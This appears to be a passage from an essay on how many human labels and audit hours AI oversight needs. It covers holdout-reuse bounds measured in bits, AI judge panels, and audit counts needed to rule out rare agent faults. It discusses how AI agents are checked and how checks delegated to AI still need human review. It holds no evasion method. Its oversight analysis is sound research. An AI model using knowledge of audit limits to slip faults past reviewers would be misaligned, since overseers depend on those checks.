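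Developers can still reuse a test to a limited extent, and the limit can be expressed in bits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a theorem for a developer who learns something about a test set and then makes choices based on it. If that information could have taken K different values, the chance of a misleading result is at most K times what it would be with a fresh test. For b bits of information, K is 2ᵇ.

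Suppose the company tests versions of an AI judge on 500 episodes with trusted labels. For a version chosen in advance, a standard bound puts the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than 10 percentage points at no more than about 0.00009. If the developers see only pass or fail for each of ten versions and use those results to build an eleventh, they have learned at most 10 bits, so the chance of a misleading result for the eleventh is at most 2^10 = 1,024 times as large, or about 9%. After 14 bits the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, although the test may still be useful in practice. Training directly on the labels can reveal up to 500 bits.

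Such reuse works for judges because the same 500 episodes can test every version of a judge. A new version of the agent, however, produces new episodes, which need new verdicts unless a program can grade them. Last year's audits remain a valid measure of last year's model even if its successor has trained on them.

Even within testing, several tasks can draw on the same supply of labels. According to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), a company that wants to use a panel of AI judges has to divide its human labels among picking promising judges, fitting the rule that combines their verdicts, and choosing among the resulting panels. Comparing more panels takes more labels at the last stage, because the panel that scores best out of many may have been lucky.

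### The cases for and against a binding budget

The strongest argument that a shared bit budget limits oversight concerns rare faults in agents that are already good. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that delegating checks to AI doesn't remove the limit, because the AI's checks also need checking, and the final check falls to an accountable human reviewer with limited capacity. Better accuracy can make checking harder, because people are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. Total errors can also rise if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

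The time needed for audits supports this. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 audits that find no failures. At two hours each, those audits would take 60,000 hours, or six years of the company's whole budget, for one version of one agent. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* goes further and predicts that all available human labour will be too little for robust alignment, so it calls for models that learn from fewer examples.

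The best argument that a shared bit budget doesn't limit oversight applies to training. Most of what designers want is ordinary and well covered in pretraining data, so feedback may only have to steer the model towards what it has already learned. Designers can also write down many of their wishes instead of expressing them through verdicts, and lessons from one episode help with others. AI judges can then apply these instructions and lessons widely. *DIAL* (2026) combined the judgements of up to 21 AI models with as few as 60 human labels on one set of comparisons and 300 on another. This worked well even with small label budgets, where human labels alone often couldn't produce a usable estimate.

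Both cases can be right, because training can draw on many other sources, while an audit needs fresh episodes and a judge who doesn't share the agent's blind spots. The company in the example should therefore probably take hours away from ability training, where automatic tests can replace much of the human feedback. Moving all 4,000 of those hours to audits would raise the number of audits from 1,000 to 3,000. If reviewers missed nothing and found no faults, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.1%, still ten times the 1-in-10,000 rate.
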